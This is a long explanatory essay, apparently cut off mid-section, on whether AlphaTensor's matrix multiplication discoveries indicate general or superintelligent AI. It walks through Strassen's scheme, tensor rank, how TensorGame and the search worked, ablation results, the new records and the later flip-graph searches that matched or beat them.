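# Whether AlphaTensor's matrix multiplication algorithms are evidence of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence

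## Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

AlphaTensor, an AI system that the London research company DeepMind, part of the Alphabet group, presented in October 2022, searches for ways to multiply small matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Its developers, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), reported in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* that it had found several methods that use fewer multiplications than any previously known. Neural networks and much of scientific computing rely on matrix multiplication, and mathematicians had been trying to reduce the number of multiplications it requires since 1969. Someone could understandably read the result as a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI of roughly human ability and breadth, or of superintelligence, which is AI far beyond any human. Whether it is such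 a sign depends in good part on the sort of problem AlphaTensor solved, which can be explained with little more than school arithmetic.

### Eight multiplications, then seven

To get one entry of the product of two matrices A and B, one multiplies a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and adds up the results. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top-left entry of the product is then 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the same procedure gives 22 beside it and 43 and 50 below. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications and one addition, so the whole product takes eight multiplications and four additions. The survey *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Bläser, 2013) gives the general count for this textbook method, which is n³ multiplications and n²(n − 1) additions for n × n matrices.

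For centuries people took this to be the best possible. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), the German mathematician Volker Strassen set out to prove that 2 × 2 matrices need eight multiplications, could not find the proof, and after a while saw why: seven are enough. Write a12 for the entry in row 1, column 2 of A, and likewise for B and for the product C. Strassen (1969), in *Gaussian Elimination is not Optimal*, first computes seven products:

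- p1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
- p2 = (a21 + a22) b11
- p3 = a11 (b12 − b22)
- p4 = a22 (b21 − b11)
- p5 = (a11 + a12) b22
- p6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
- p7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

The entries of C then need only additions and subtractions:

- c11 = p1 + p4 − p5 + p7
- c12 = p3 + p5
- c21 = p2 + p4
- c22 = p1 − p2 + p3 + p6

For the matrices above, the seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30, so c11 = 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, as before. We can see why this always works by using letters instead of numbers. Multiplying out p1 gives the wanted a11b11 and three unwanted products, one of which is a11b22. That product also appears in p5, so subtracting p5 removes it. The other unwanted products cancel in the same way.

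Strassen's method is inefficient for a single pair of 2 × 2 matrices, since it uses 18 additions where the textbook method uses four. That may be why it took so long to find. Harry Lewis, who edited a 2021 reprint of Strassen's paper, writes in his introduction that any high school student might have found the seven products between classes, but nobody had because nobody had a reason to try. Similarly, if no human had found an algorithm before AlphaTensor did, that may only mean that few people had looked for it.

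### What one multiplication is worth

Reducing the number of multiplications in the 2 × 2 case is useful because the entries can themselves be matrices. Strassen's method still works then, even though XY and YX generally differ for matrices, because each of its products keeps the factor from A to the left of the factor from B. If two 4 × 4 matrices are each divided into four 2 × 2 blocks, the method needs seven block products. Each of those takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of the textbook method's 64. An 8 × 8 product takes 343 instead of 512. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which must be halved ten times to reach single numbers, the total is about 282 million instead of 1,074 million.

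Strassen's method still saves operations on large matrices despite its extra additions, because adding two n × n matrices takes only n² operations, while multiplying them takes far more. Bläser gives the exact count for matrices of size 2^k as 7^k multiplications and 6(7^k − 4^k) additions and subtractions. By that count, a recursion that runs all the way down to single numbers uses more operations than the standard method at size 512, and about 8 per cent fewer at size 1,024. Strassen reduced the total further by stopping at blocks of 17 to 32 rows and multiplying those with the standard method. This keeps the total below 4.7 n^2.807, compared with about 2n³ for the standard method alone.

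A scheme is an explicit recipe of this kind for matrices of a fixed size. Suppose a scheme multiplies n × n matrices with R multiplications. Applying it recursively to matrices of size N = n^k takes k levels and R^k multiplications. Since k = log_n(N), R^k equals N^(log_n R). With n = 2, this gives N³ for R = 8 and about N^2.807 for R = 7. Schemes can therefore be judged by the count R or by the exponent log_n(R), which measures how fast the number of multiplications grows with matrix size. The best known scheme for 3 × 3 matrices uses 23 multiplications instead of 27, a larger proportional saving than Strassen's 7 instead of 8, but its exponent is higher, at about 2.854. A 3 × 3 scheme would need at most 21 multiplications to beat repeated use of the 2 × 2 one on large matrices.

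### The tensor and its rank

A computer can search for these methods more easily when the problem is written as a table. For 2 × 2 matrices, the table is a cube of 64 cells, with the four entries of A along one edge, the four entries of B along a second and the four entries of C along the third. A cell contains a 1 if its entry of A times its entry of B is one of the terms that add up to its entry of C, and a 0 otherwise. Because c11 = a11b11 + a12b21, the cells (a11, b11, c11) and (a12, b21, c11) each contain a 1. The cube contains eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the textbook method. It is called the matrix multiplication tensor (a tensor here is just a three-dimensional table of numbers), and it stays the same whatever numbers the two matrices contain.

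Each multiplication has its own table. For example, Strassen's algorithm computes p5 = (a11 + a12) b22, then subtracts it when computing c11 and adds it when computing c12. The coefficients form three lists: (1, 1, 0, 0) for the entries of A, (0, 0, 0, 1) for B and (−1, 1, 0, 0) for C. Each cell of the cube-shaped table is the product of the corresponding three numbers, one from each list. Mathematicians call a table built this way from three lists a rank-one term. The table for p5 has four non-zero cells, of which only (a12, b22, c12) matches the target. Strassen's other terms cancel the remaining three.

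*Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) defines a scheme as a set of rank-one terms that add up to the matrix multiplication tensor. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of such terms needed. For example, the complex product (x0 + x1i)(y0 + y1i) can be computed with three real multiplications instead of the four it seems to need. These are x0y0, x1y1 and (x0 + x1)(y0 + y1), and subtracting the first two from the third leaves x0y1 + x1y0. The rank of that tensor is therefore at most three. For 2 × 2 matrices the rank is exactly seven, and Strassen's scheme is essentially the only one with seven terms. The rank is unknown even for 3 × 3 matrices, though Kauers and Moosbauer put it between 19 and 23.

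Finding the rank of a three-dimensional tensor is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But checking a proposed scheme is easy, since it only requires adding up the terms and comparing the result with the target, cell by cell. A program that searches for schemes can therefore grade all its own attempts instantly, without error and without a human judge, which is possible in few other intellectual tasks.

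Some schemes work only in characteristic 2, the arithmetic of single bits, where 1 + 1 = 0. Addition and subtraction are the same there, and any term added to itself is zero. For example, computing x² + y² takes two multiplications with real numbers but only one in characteristic 2, because (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² and 2xy is zero. Any scheme with whole-number coefficients also works in characteristic 2, but a scheme from characteristic 2 may give wrong answers for ordinary numbers, so a record there is weaker than a general one.

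### The records before October 2022

Research on fast matrix multiplication had long since divided into two programmes with little in common. One concerns the exponent ω, the smallest power of n that describes how the number of operations needed to multiply n × n matrices grows with n. (Strictly, ω is the greatest lower bound of the numbers β for which the rank of the n × n tensor stays below some constant times n^β.) Strassen's scheme shows that ω is at most 2.807, and it cannot be less than 2 because writing down the answer takes n² steps. Arnold Schönhage lowered the bound to 2.522 in 1981, and after that the gains became very small. Quanta Magazine reports that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered it from 2.3728639 to 2.3728596 in a paper of October 2020. In 2022 the bound still stood near 2.37. The methods behind these bounds save operations only on matrices too large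 for any computer, and they are not meant to give a usable scheme for any particular small size. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preprint in November 2026 that puts ω at exactly 9/4, with a proof that a computer has partly checked.

The other programme, to which AlphaTensor belongs, is the search for explicit schemes at small, fixed sizes. People first searched by hand, finding Strassen's scheme with seven multiplications and then, in 1976, Julian Laderman's with 23 for 3 × 3 matrices. Later researchers used computers. One method, numerical optimisation, starts with arbitrary coefficients and adjusts them little by little until the terms add up to the tensor. Another uses SAT solvers, programs that decide whether some assignment of true and false can satisfy a long list of logical conditions. *SAT Solvers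 and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) explains how to convert the problem into such conditions. A 3 × 3 scheme with 23 multiplications is a solution of 729 cubic equations, one for each cell of the tensor, in 621 unknown coefficients. In characteristic 2 each coefficient is 0 or 1, so the equations can be written as logical conditions. Most of the solutions then "lift" to ordinary arithmetic. Moosbauer (2023), in a talk also called *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, describes this step as correcting the coefficients so that the equations hold modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on.

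Courtois and colleagues tried some 500 solvers and variants on this problem for *A New General-Purpose Method to Multiply 3x3 Matrices Using Only 23 Multiplications* (2011), and could eventually obtain a solution in a few days on a single processor. *Local Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2019), by Heule, Kauers and Seidl, reports more than 13,000 new 3 × 3 schemes, found using about 35 years of processor time. All of them used 23 multiplications, and none could be cut to 22. General-purpose logic software was therefore finding large numbers of schemes that no person had written down several years before AlphaTensor.

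Larger sizes were less well explored. By Moosbauer's formula, a 4 × 4 scheme with 48 multiplications would have to satisfy 4,096 equations in 2,304 unknowns. These were the best counts when AlphaTensor arrived, with the power of N that each gives under recursion:

| Size | Textbook | Best known | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 8 | 7 | 2.807 |
| 3 × 3 | 27 | 23 | 2.854 |
| 4 × 4 | 64 | 49 | 2.807 |
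| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 100 | 80 | 2.855 |
| 5 × 5 | 125 | 98 | 2.849 |

The counts of 49, 80 and 98 were the lowest known in both ordinary arithmetic and characteristic 2. Reducing the 49 mattered most, because a 4 × 4 scheme with just one fewer multiplication would improve on Strassen's exponent of 2.807, whereas a 5 × 5 scheme would have to go from 98 to 91 to do so.

The 49 comes from using Strassen's scheme twice, and Fawzi and colleagues note that every 4 × 4 scheme of that length then known had this structure. For 5 × 5, Sedoglavic and Smirnov (2021), in *The tensor rank of 5 × 5 matrices multiplication*, found a way to multiply a 3 × 5 by a 5 × 5 matrix with 58 multiplications. The best known scheme for 2 × 5 by 5 × 5 takes 40 for the remaining two rows, which brings the total to 98. Using that 40-multiplication scheme twice requires 80. All three records can be reached by combining smaller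 schemes, and nobody had found a scheme designed for the whole size that did better.

Fawzi and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier computational approach could handle the 4 × 4 tensor. That is perhaps a little strong, since Sedoglavic and Smirnov had set their record the year before on a larger tensor, the one for 3 × 5 by 5 × 5, which has 5,625 cells to the 4 × 4 tensor's 4,096. But if the claim is even roughly right, the record of 49 multiplications stood for half a century partly because the tools for attacking it were poor, so its age alone does not show how much intelligence was needed to beat it.

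AlphaTensor beat the previous record in characteristic 2. A narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. An AGI has roughly human-level ability across a wide range of intellectual tasks, though its exact definition is part of the dispute. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual domains. Does a discovery without human precedent in one task show that a system is an AGI or a superintelligence?

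## How AlphaTensor worked and what it found in October 2022

DeepMind adapted AlphaTensor from its earlier program AlphaZero, which had taught itself to play chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi better than any human. AlphaZero plays games, so the developers first had to turn the search for matrix multiplication algorithms into a game, which they called TensorGame. Whether AlphaTensor's discoveries are evidence of general ability depends partly on how much of the work the program did and how much its designers had done beforehand.

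### TensorGame

TensorGame is a single-player game whose board starts as the matrix multiplication tensor for some size. On each move, the player chooses three lists of numbers, u, v and w, which contain coefficients for the entries of A, B and C. The lists define a rank-one term, and the game subtracts that term from the board, so the cell in position (i, j, k) decreases by u_i × v_j × w_k. The game ends when every cell is zero. The subtracted terms then add up to the original tensor, so they form a scheme with one multiplication per move.

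For 2 × 2 matrices, the board starts with eight 1s among its 64 cells. A player can remove them one at a time. If u is 1 for a11, v is 1 for b11, w is 1 for c11 and all three are 0 elsewhere, the move clears the cell (a11, b11, c11) and changes nothing else. Eight such moves clear the board and amount to the textbook method.

Strassen's seven products are a shorter game. The first, p1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22), goes into both c11 and c22, so its term has eight non-zero cells. Only two of them, (a11, b11, c11) and (a22, b22, c22), coincide with 1s on the board. Subtracting the term clears those two and puts −1 in six cells that were empty, which raises the number of non-zero cells from eight to twelve. The second product, p2 = (a21 + a22) b11, enters c21 with a plus sign and c22 with a minus sign. It clears two cells and fills two others, so the count stays at twelve. The whole game goes like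 this:

| Moves played | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero cells | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

After five moves the board is no emptier than at the start, yet it is only two moves from being cleared. A player who judged each move by how many cells it cleared would never have started with p1. To play well, a player has to estimate how many more moves the board needs. The smallest number of moves that can clear a board is its rank.

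Fawzi and colleagues deduct one point from the player's score for each move. They stop every game after 125 moves and, if the board is not clear by then, also deduct an upper bound on the rank of the remaining tensor. The program computes this bound quickly by slicing the tensor into matrices and adding up their ranks. An unfinished game therefore scores higher the closer it came to clearing the board, so a beginner can learn from it.

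The designers also restricted the numbers in the three lists. In ordinary arithmetic each must be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and in characteristic 2 it must be 0 or 1. Using whole numbers prevents rounding errors from making a board look clear when it isn't. Even with this restriction, a move for 4 × 4 matrices consists of 48 numbers with five options each, which gives about 3.6 × 10^33 possible moves, compared with a few hundred in Go. *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, DeepMind's announcement of the work (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), puts the difference at 30 orders of magnitude.

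The announcement also emphasizes that AlphaTensor's algorithms are "provably correct". The rules of the game guarantee this for any player, because people designed the game so that winning means finding a correct scheme. *Article Review Google's AlphaTensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the following week, compares the emphasis on correctness to praising a chess program for making only legal moves.

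### How the program chooses a move

No computer can go through 10^33 moves, so AlphaTensor has to pick a few worth considering. It does this with a neural network, which is a formula with a very large number of adjustable parameters. The network takes the board and the last few moves as input and produces two outputs.

One output, the policy, assigns probabilities to moves, and the program draws 32 moves at random from those probabilities. There are too many possible moves to store a probability for each, so the network builds each move in pieces, and the probabilities for each piece depend on the pieces before it. The other output, the value, estimates how many points the program will lose in the rest of the game. The network gives this estimate as eight figures ranging from pessimistic to optimistic, and the program averages the most optimistic ones. This optimism is less risky than it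 would be in chess because TensorGame has no opponent to exploit it and no element of chance. Fawzi and colleagues also cared only about the best game the program could find, even if most of its games were poor.

The program does not rely on these first impressions alone. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method that AlphaZero used. It plays up to 800 simulated continuations and keeps them in a tree whose branches are moves. Each simulation starts at the current board and follows branches already in the tree until it reaches a board that the network has not yet evaluated. There the network proposes 32 new moves and estimates the value, and the program updates the averages for all the branches that led there. Whenever the path divides, the program takes the move a for which this quantity is largest:

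Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through a, π(a) is the share of the network's 32 draws that were a, N(a) is the number of visits to a, N is the total number of visits to all the moves at that point, and c sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose two moves have the same π(a), and the search has visited one of them 50 times and the other never. The second part of the formula is then 51 times as large for the untried move. The search therefore tries many moves at first and later concentrates on those with good results. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same board, because the order of terms in a sum does not matter, and the program merges these sequences.

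After the simulations, the number of visits to each move is usually a better guide than the original policy because it reflects looking ahead. The program therefore trains the network to give higher probabilities to the moves the search visited most and to predict the game's eventual score. A better network improves the next search, which produces better training data. AlphaZero became superhuman at board games through the same loop.

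### Help from the designers

The loop alone was not enough for TensorGame, because clearing a board in few moves is so hard that a program playing from scratch produces few good games to learn from. Finding the terms that add up to a given tensor is hard, but adding up given terms is trivial, so Fawzi and colleagues generated 5 million examples by adding up randomly chosen terms and trained the network to recover the terms from the total. In ordinary arithmetic, about 80 per cent of the random coefficients were zero and nearly all the rest were 1 or −1. These examples made up 90 per cent of the training data for the first 10,000 steps and 25 per cent after that, when most of the data came from the program's own games. None of the examples was a known matrix multiplication scheme, which is the basis for the announcement's claim that the program started without any knowledge of existing algorithms.

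The designers also helped AlphaTensor by changing the basis, which means writing the matrix multiplication tensor in different coordinates, much as the same position on a map can be given as distances north and east or as distances north-east and south-east. The numbers in the tensor's cells change, but its rank does not, and any scheme found in the new coordinates converts back into an ordinary one. The designers prepared about 100,000 random versions of the tensor, and the program could solve the original problem by solving any of them. Fewer than one game in 300 used the original form. Changing the basis also loosened the restriction on coefficients. Some of the 4 × 4 schemes contain −3 or −4 after conversion, which no single move in the original coordinates could have produced.

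The designers also built knowledge about tensors into the network's structure. Reordering the slices of a tensor leaves its rank unchanged, so they made the network disregard the order of rows and columns. They also had the slices reordered at random and signs flipped each time the program ran the network, which gave it further equivalent versions of the same tensor.

In the supplement to their paper, Fawzi and colleagues report what happened when they left out one component at a time and repeated the search for 4 × 4 schemes in ordinary arithmetic:

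| Component left out | Multiplications in the best scheme found |
|---|---|
| Random examples | 64 |
| The program's own games | 60 |
| Changes of basis | 58 |
| Random reordering and sign flips | 53 |
| Extra training on the best games | 52 |
| The value estimate as a range of quantiles | 52 |
| None | 49 |

Without the random examples, AlphaTensor did no better on 4×4 matrices than the textbook method, which takes 64 multiplications. Without the changes of basis, it needed 58, nine more than the record of 49 set by applying Strassen's 1969 scheme twice. Learning from its own games also mattered, since a network trained only on random examples got no lower than 60. But a general game-playing program with no knowledge of tensors would evidently have discovered nothing new here.

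Training used 64 cores of TPUs, Google's own chips for machine learning, and ran for 600,000 steps with 2,048 positions in each. Meanwhile, 1,600 copies of the program, called actors, played games on newer TPUs. A run took about a week. The actors' time adds up to roughly 31 years, close to the 35 years of processor time that Heule, Kauers and Seidl had spent on 3 × 3 schemes, although a TPU does far more work in a year than an ordinary processor. The published records come from several such runs.

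### What people supplied and what the program learned

Putting these pieces together, people supplied:

- the translation of matrix multiplication into a tensor, which dates from long before DeepMind, and of the tensor into a game
- the scoring, including the penalty for unfinished games
- the set of numbers allowed in a move, and the limit of 125 moves
- the symmetries, in the form of changes of basis, reorderings and sign flips
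- the architecture of the network and the search method
- the procedure for generating random examples.

The program learned which moves were worth trying on a given board and how many more moves the board was likely to need. Nobody wrote rules for either, and probably nobody could have, because the first move of Strassen's game makes the board worse by any obvious measure, and for larger matrices people have even less to go on. Learning this was a real achievement, but people had already fully set up the problem. Alhussein Fawzi, the paper's lead author, made a similar point in an interview for Communications of the ACM's *Better Algorithms through Faster Math*: "An important contribution of AlphaTensor is in the formulation process itself". The LessWrong post gives most of the credit to the idea of expressing matrix multiplication as a game, and notes that mathematicians have used computers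 to search large spaces for decades.

### The new schemes

Fawzi and colleagues trained AlphaTensor on every size of problem in which no dimension exceeds 5. There are 20 such sizes if one leaves out mere rearrangements, and AlphaTensor equalled or beat the existing record at all of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*, the trained program rediscovered Strassen's scheme within minutes. It also matched Laderman's 23 multiplications for 3 × 3. These are the five sizes at which it set a new record in at least one kind of arithmetic:

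| Size | Best before | AlphaTensor, ordinary arithmetic | AlphaTensor, characteristic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 5 | 48 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 × 4 | 49 | 49 | 47 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | 64 | 63 | 63 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5 × 5 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

The 4 × 4 result in characteristic 2 got the most attention, because it was the first improvement on using Strassen's scheme twice. Applied recursively to 1,024 × 1,024 matrices of single bits, it takes about 229 million multiplications instead of 282 million. Its exponent is below 2.778, compared with Strassen's 2.807. The 96-multiplication scheme for 5 × 5 matrices was also a record, but it would have to use 91 or fewer to beat Strassen's exponent. Kauers and Moosbauer reduced the count to 95 within days by a different method.

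Schemes from characteristic 2 often lift to ordinary arithmetic, so the developers tried to convert both of these. They kept every zero in place and used a SAT solver to check whether any choice of plus and minus signs for the 1s would make the scheme valid for all numbers. The solver proved that no choice would, for any of the 47-multiplication schemes AlphaTensor had found or for the ones with 96. The supplement notes that this does not rule out other ordinary schemes of the same length. Communications of the ACM reported that AlphaTensor had cut 4 × 4 multiplication from 49 steps to 47, but did not mention that the method works only where 1 + 1 = 0.

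In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor's largest gain was for multiplying 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 matrices, where it reduced the number of multiplications from 80 to 76. The old record combined two smaller schemes. The new scheme did not improve on Strassen's for large matrices. Used recursively, it gives an exponent of about 2.821, and the new schemes for the other two rectangular sizes do no better.

Fawzi and colleagues used the new schemes as building blocks and set records in ordinary arithmetic for more than 70 sizes with dimensions up to 12. The network itself never worked on anything larger than 5 × 5 by 5 × 5. For larger matrices, a conventional program tried different ways of dividing them into blocks and kept the best. For example, the record for multiplying a 5 × 8 by an 8 × 10 matrix fell from 291 multiplications to 287. The old total equals four block products at 48 multiplications each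 and three at 33. AlphaTensor had reduced the 3 × 4 by 4 × 5 scheme from 48 multiplications to 47, and using that scheme four times accounts for the whole saving. Many of the records probably follow from a few discoveries in this way, so their number is less impressive than it sounds.

AlphaTensor also found more than 50,000 schemes that multiply 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic with 49 multiplications, which did not set a record. Many of these could be equivalent, since reordering factors or changing coordinates turns one valid scheme into another. The developers therefore calculated quantities that such changes don't affect, and counted two schemes as different only when these quantities differed. At least 14,235 schemes were different by this test, and none was equivalent to using Strassen's scheme twice. Mathematicians may find this more interesting than the records, because it shows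 that schemes with 49 multiplications are far more varied than anyone had known.

### A new algorithm that people completed

The same method works for other operations that combine two sets of numbers by multiplying and adding, such as the product of a vector and a skew-symmetric matrix. This is a square matrix in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal (a_ji = −a_ij), so the diagonal is zero. The best previous algorithms needed about n² multiplications for an n × n matrix. AlphaTensor found algorithms with fewer multiplications for small cases, from n = 3 to n = 6. Its developers noticed a pattern in some of them, extended it to every n and proved it correct. The resulting algorithm uses (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as before. For n = 10, it uses 54, while the direct method uses 90.

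Entry i of the result is the sum of a_ij × b_j over all j, and each term equals a_ij(b_j − b_i) + a_ij b_i. In each row, the second parts share the factor b_i, so adding up the a_ij first leaves only one multiplication. In the first part, swapping i and j changes the sign of both a_ij and (b_j − b_i), so their product stays the same, and the program can compute it once and use it in two rows. That makes n(n − 1)/2 shared products and n others, and a further trick saves one. No algorithm can do much better for large n, since the matrix contains n(n − 1)/2 independent numbers.

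This is perhaps AlphaTensor's cleanest result, since it holds for ordinary numbers and for all sizes, and the saving approaches a factor of two. AlphaTensor produced many schemes of the same length, and Fawzi and colleagues describe noticing a peculiar structure in many of them, forming a hypothesis from it and proving it. A scheme for square matrices extends to larger sizes by recursion, but here people had to find the general rule, because AlphaTensor had no means of stating one, let alone proving it.

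The developers also had AlphaTensor look for the fastest way to compute a circular convolution, an operation common in signal processing, in an arithmetic with only 17 numbers. It found the discrete Fourier transform, which is known to be optimal, for lengths 2, 4 and 8. The method carried over to this new problem fairly well, but the developers first had to rebuild parts of the system. They split each move into three, gave the network extra inputs to help it with the unusual arithmetic, added two penalties, and trained a separate program for each length.

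### Transfer between sizes

Transfer, the use of what a system learned on one task to do better on another, matters more than any record for the question of generality. Fawzi and colleagues call it a crucial aspect of AlphaTensor. They trained a single network on all the sizes at once, padding the smaller tensors with zeros so that all had the same dimensions. They chose a size at random at the start of each game and gave the network no information about how the sizes were related.

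The main evidence that training on other sizes helped is in the supplement, and all of it comes from characteristic 2. A program trained on every size up to 5 found a 4 × 4 scheme with 47 multiplications, while one trained only on 4 × 4 found nothing better than 49. AlphaTensor's best-known result therefore depended on training on other sizes.

The developers looked more closely at one of the runs that had reached 47. They started a new program from scratch and added the schemes already found for two smaller sizes, 3 × 3 by 3 × 4 and 3 × 4 by 4 × 4, to its training examples. It very quickly rediscovered schemes with 47 multiplications for 4 × 4, but it did not do so when given the schemes for either size alone. The program cannot simply have attached an extra row to a smaller scheme, because the best scheme for 3 × 4 by 4 × 4 takes 38 multiplications and the textbook method takes 16 for the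 remaining row, which makes 54. The smaller schemes must have helped in some less obvious way, which the supplement does not identify.

Some learning also transferred between the two kinds of arithmetic. A program trained on both found a different selection of schemes in ordinary arithmetic from one trained on ordinary arithmetic alone. This added variety, but the schemes were no shorter.

This is good evidence that the network learned something about matrix multiplication tensors in general, not just a separate solution for each. But the range of tasks was narrow, since every one was the same game, with the same moves and scoring, on boards that people had made the same size. The detailed analysis covers one run, and neither the paper nor its supplement tests transfer to a different kind of problem.

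### Schemes for particular chips

The number of multiplications is only a rough guide to how long a computation takes on real hardware, because additions and moving data also take time. Fawzi and colleagues therefore had AlphaTensor optimise running time directly. Each time it completed a valid scheme, a separate computer timed the scheme on the target chip, and that time became part of the score. The rest of the game stayed the same. They used Nvidia's V100 graphics processor (GPU) and Google's TPU v2, with 8,192 × 8,192 matrices divided into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks.

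The following figures are percentage gains in speed over the standard multiplication routine on the same chip:

| Matrix size | GPU, Strassen twice | GPU, AlphaTensor | TPU, Strassen twice | TPU, AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 10.3 |
| 12,288 | 10.1 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 13.9 |
| 16,384 | 13.8 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| 20,480 | 21.3 | 23.9 | 8.4 | 13.9 |

DeepMind announced that these algorithms were 10–20 per cent faster than the commonly used ones. That is a fair comparison with the standard routine, but much of the gain was already available from Strassen's scheme. Over the seven sizes in the paper, AlphaTensor's advantage over applying Strassen's scheme twice was between 2.6 and 5.5 percentage points. The tuned schemes use 49 multiplications, the same as Strassen's applied twice, and more additions. They are faster because the software that prepares the calculation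 for the chip can merge many of those additions with other steps. The gain depends on the chip, and schemes run on the chip they were not tuned for gained only 2.8 and 4.4 per cent.

Graphics processors change their clock speed as they run, which made the gains hard to measure. A simple test of one scheme gave gains over Strassen's of anywhere from 4 to 11.6 per cent, so the developers timed the two schemes alternately and took the median of the ratios. They left out the time needed to divide the matrices into blocks and reassemble the result, reasoning that better code could make it negligible. The LessWrong post argues that there must be a reason why the standard routine does not use Strassen's scheme, if that scheme is faster and has been available since 1969. It suggests numerical stability, the tendency of small rounding errors to stay small. Fawzi and colleagues did not optimise for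 stability, although by their measures at least one of AlphaTensor's schemes was slightly more stable than using Strassen's twice.

### What it did not do

For square matrices in ordinary arithmetic, the case that matters most in practice, AlphaTensor matched the best known multiplication counts at the sizes it worked on directly, 2 × 2 through 5 × 5, but beat none of them. It also did not show that any of its schemes was the shortest possible. Completing a game proves that a certain number of multiplications is enough, but no number of games can prove that fewer would fail.

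AlphaTensor also did not improve the upper bound on the exponent ω. Its best figure, 2.778, applied only in characteristic 2 and was far above the general bound of about 2.37. The comparison is a little unfair, since Fawzi and colleagues were looking for usable schemes, which the methods behind that bound do not provide. But anyone who heard that an AI had made progress on a 50-year-old problem about the fastest way to multiply matrices could easily have thought the progress was on ω.

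Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams held the record for ω at the time of the paper. Alman described the work to Quanta Magazine as a proof of concept for something that could become a breakthrough. Vassilevska Williams found it "a little overhyped" and regarded AlphaTensor as one more tool. The magazine also notes that the program cannot explain its choices, so mathematicians can learn only from the finished schemes.

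The paper acknowledges a limitation in that people must choose the allowed coefficients in advance and may exclude good schemes by doing so. Fawzi told Communications of the ACM that significant further gains would require much larger tensors, which have enormously more possible moves, and that this might require combining machine learning with more traditional mathematical methods. He also maintained that learning had been essential to the results so far, because an uninformed search could not have found the useful algorithms among so many possibilities.

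## How random search matched and then passed AlphaTensor, 2022 to 2026

Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, a search that used no machine learning had matched its most famous result. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5} is still not the end of the story* (the letters are the initials of AlphaTensor's thirteen authors), presented two new schemes for characteristic 2. One multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, as AlphaTensor's does, but the two schemes are not equivalent. Kauers and Moosbauer derived theirs from the textbook method, which uses 64 multiplications, so it does not depend on AlphaTensor's output. The other scheme multiplies 5 × 5 matrices with 95 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor's. They obtained it by altering AlphaTensor's scheme in small steps until one multiplication became superfluous.

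### Flips and reductions

The method rests on one identity. Write a ⊗ b ⊗ c for the rank-one term with the coefficient lists a, b and c. If two terms have the same list a, then

a ⊗ b ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ c′ = a ⊗ (b + b′) ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ (c′ − c)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives a ⊗ b ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ c′ − a ⊗ b′ ⊗ c. The second and fourth terms cancel, which leaves the left-hand side. Replacing two terms that share their first list in this way therefore keeps a correct scheme correct. Kauers and Moosbauer call this replacement a flip, and it also works when the terms share their second or third list.

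For example, the textbook method for 2 × 2 matrices adds a11b11 to c11 and a11b12 to c12. After a flip, it adds a11(b11 + b12) to c11 instead. It still adds a11b12 to c12, but also subtracts that product from c11 to cancel the extra term. If a11 = 1, b11 = 5 and b12 = 6, the two products change from 5 and 6 to 11 and 6, and c11 still receives 11 − 6 = 5. Both versions use two multiplications, so the flip hasn't saved any yet.

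Two terms that share two lists can be merged into one, which saves a multiplication. The sum a ⊗ b ⊗ c + a ⊗ b ⊗ c′ equals a ⊗ b ⊗ (c + c′), because the scheme was computing the same product twice. Likewise, a ⊗ b ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ c equals a ⊗ (b + b′) ⊗ c, by the school rule that xy + xz = x(y + z). Kauers and Moosbauer call such a merger a reduction, and it can also involve more than two terms. For example, a scheme that computes a11b11, a11b12 and a11(b11 + b12) can drop the third product, since it is the sum of the other two. In the textbook method, no two terms share more than one list, so nothing can be merged until flips have rearranged the terms.

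In the flip graph, each point is a scheme and each link is a flip or a reduction. For 2 × 2 matrices in characteristic 2, the graph is small enough to draw. If schemes that differ only by a symmetry count as one, the part around the textbook method has 272 points and 1,183 links, seven of which are reductions. Strassen's scheme is eight steps from the textbook method.

### The random walk

The graph for 3 × 3 matrices is too large to draw. Kauers and Moosbauer found about 600 schemes two steps from the textbook method, 20,000 at three steps and nearly 600,000 at four, and none of them allowed a reduction. Checking every nearby scheme was therefore impractical, so they had a program search at random. It flips a random pair of terms that share a list, then checks whether the new scheme or one of its neighbours allows a reduction. If so, it makes the reduction. Otherwise, it flips another pair.

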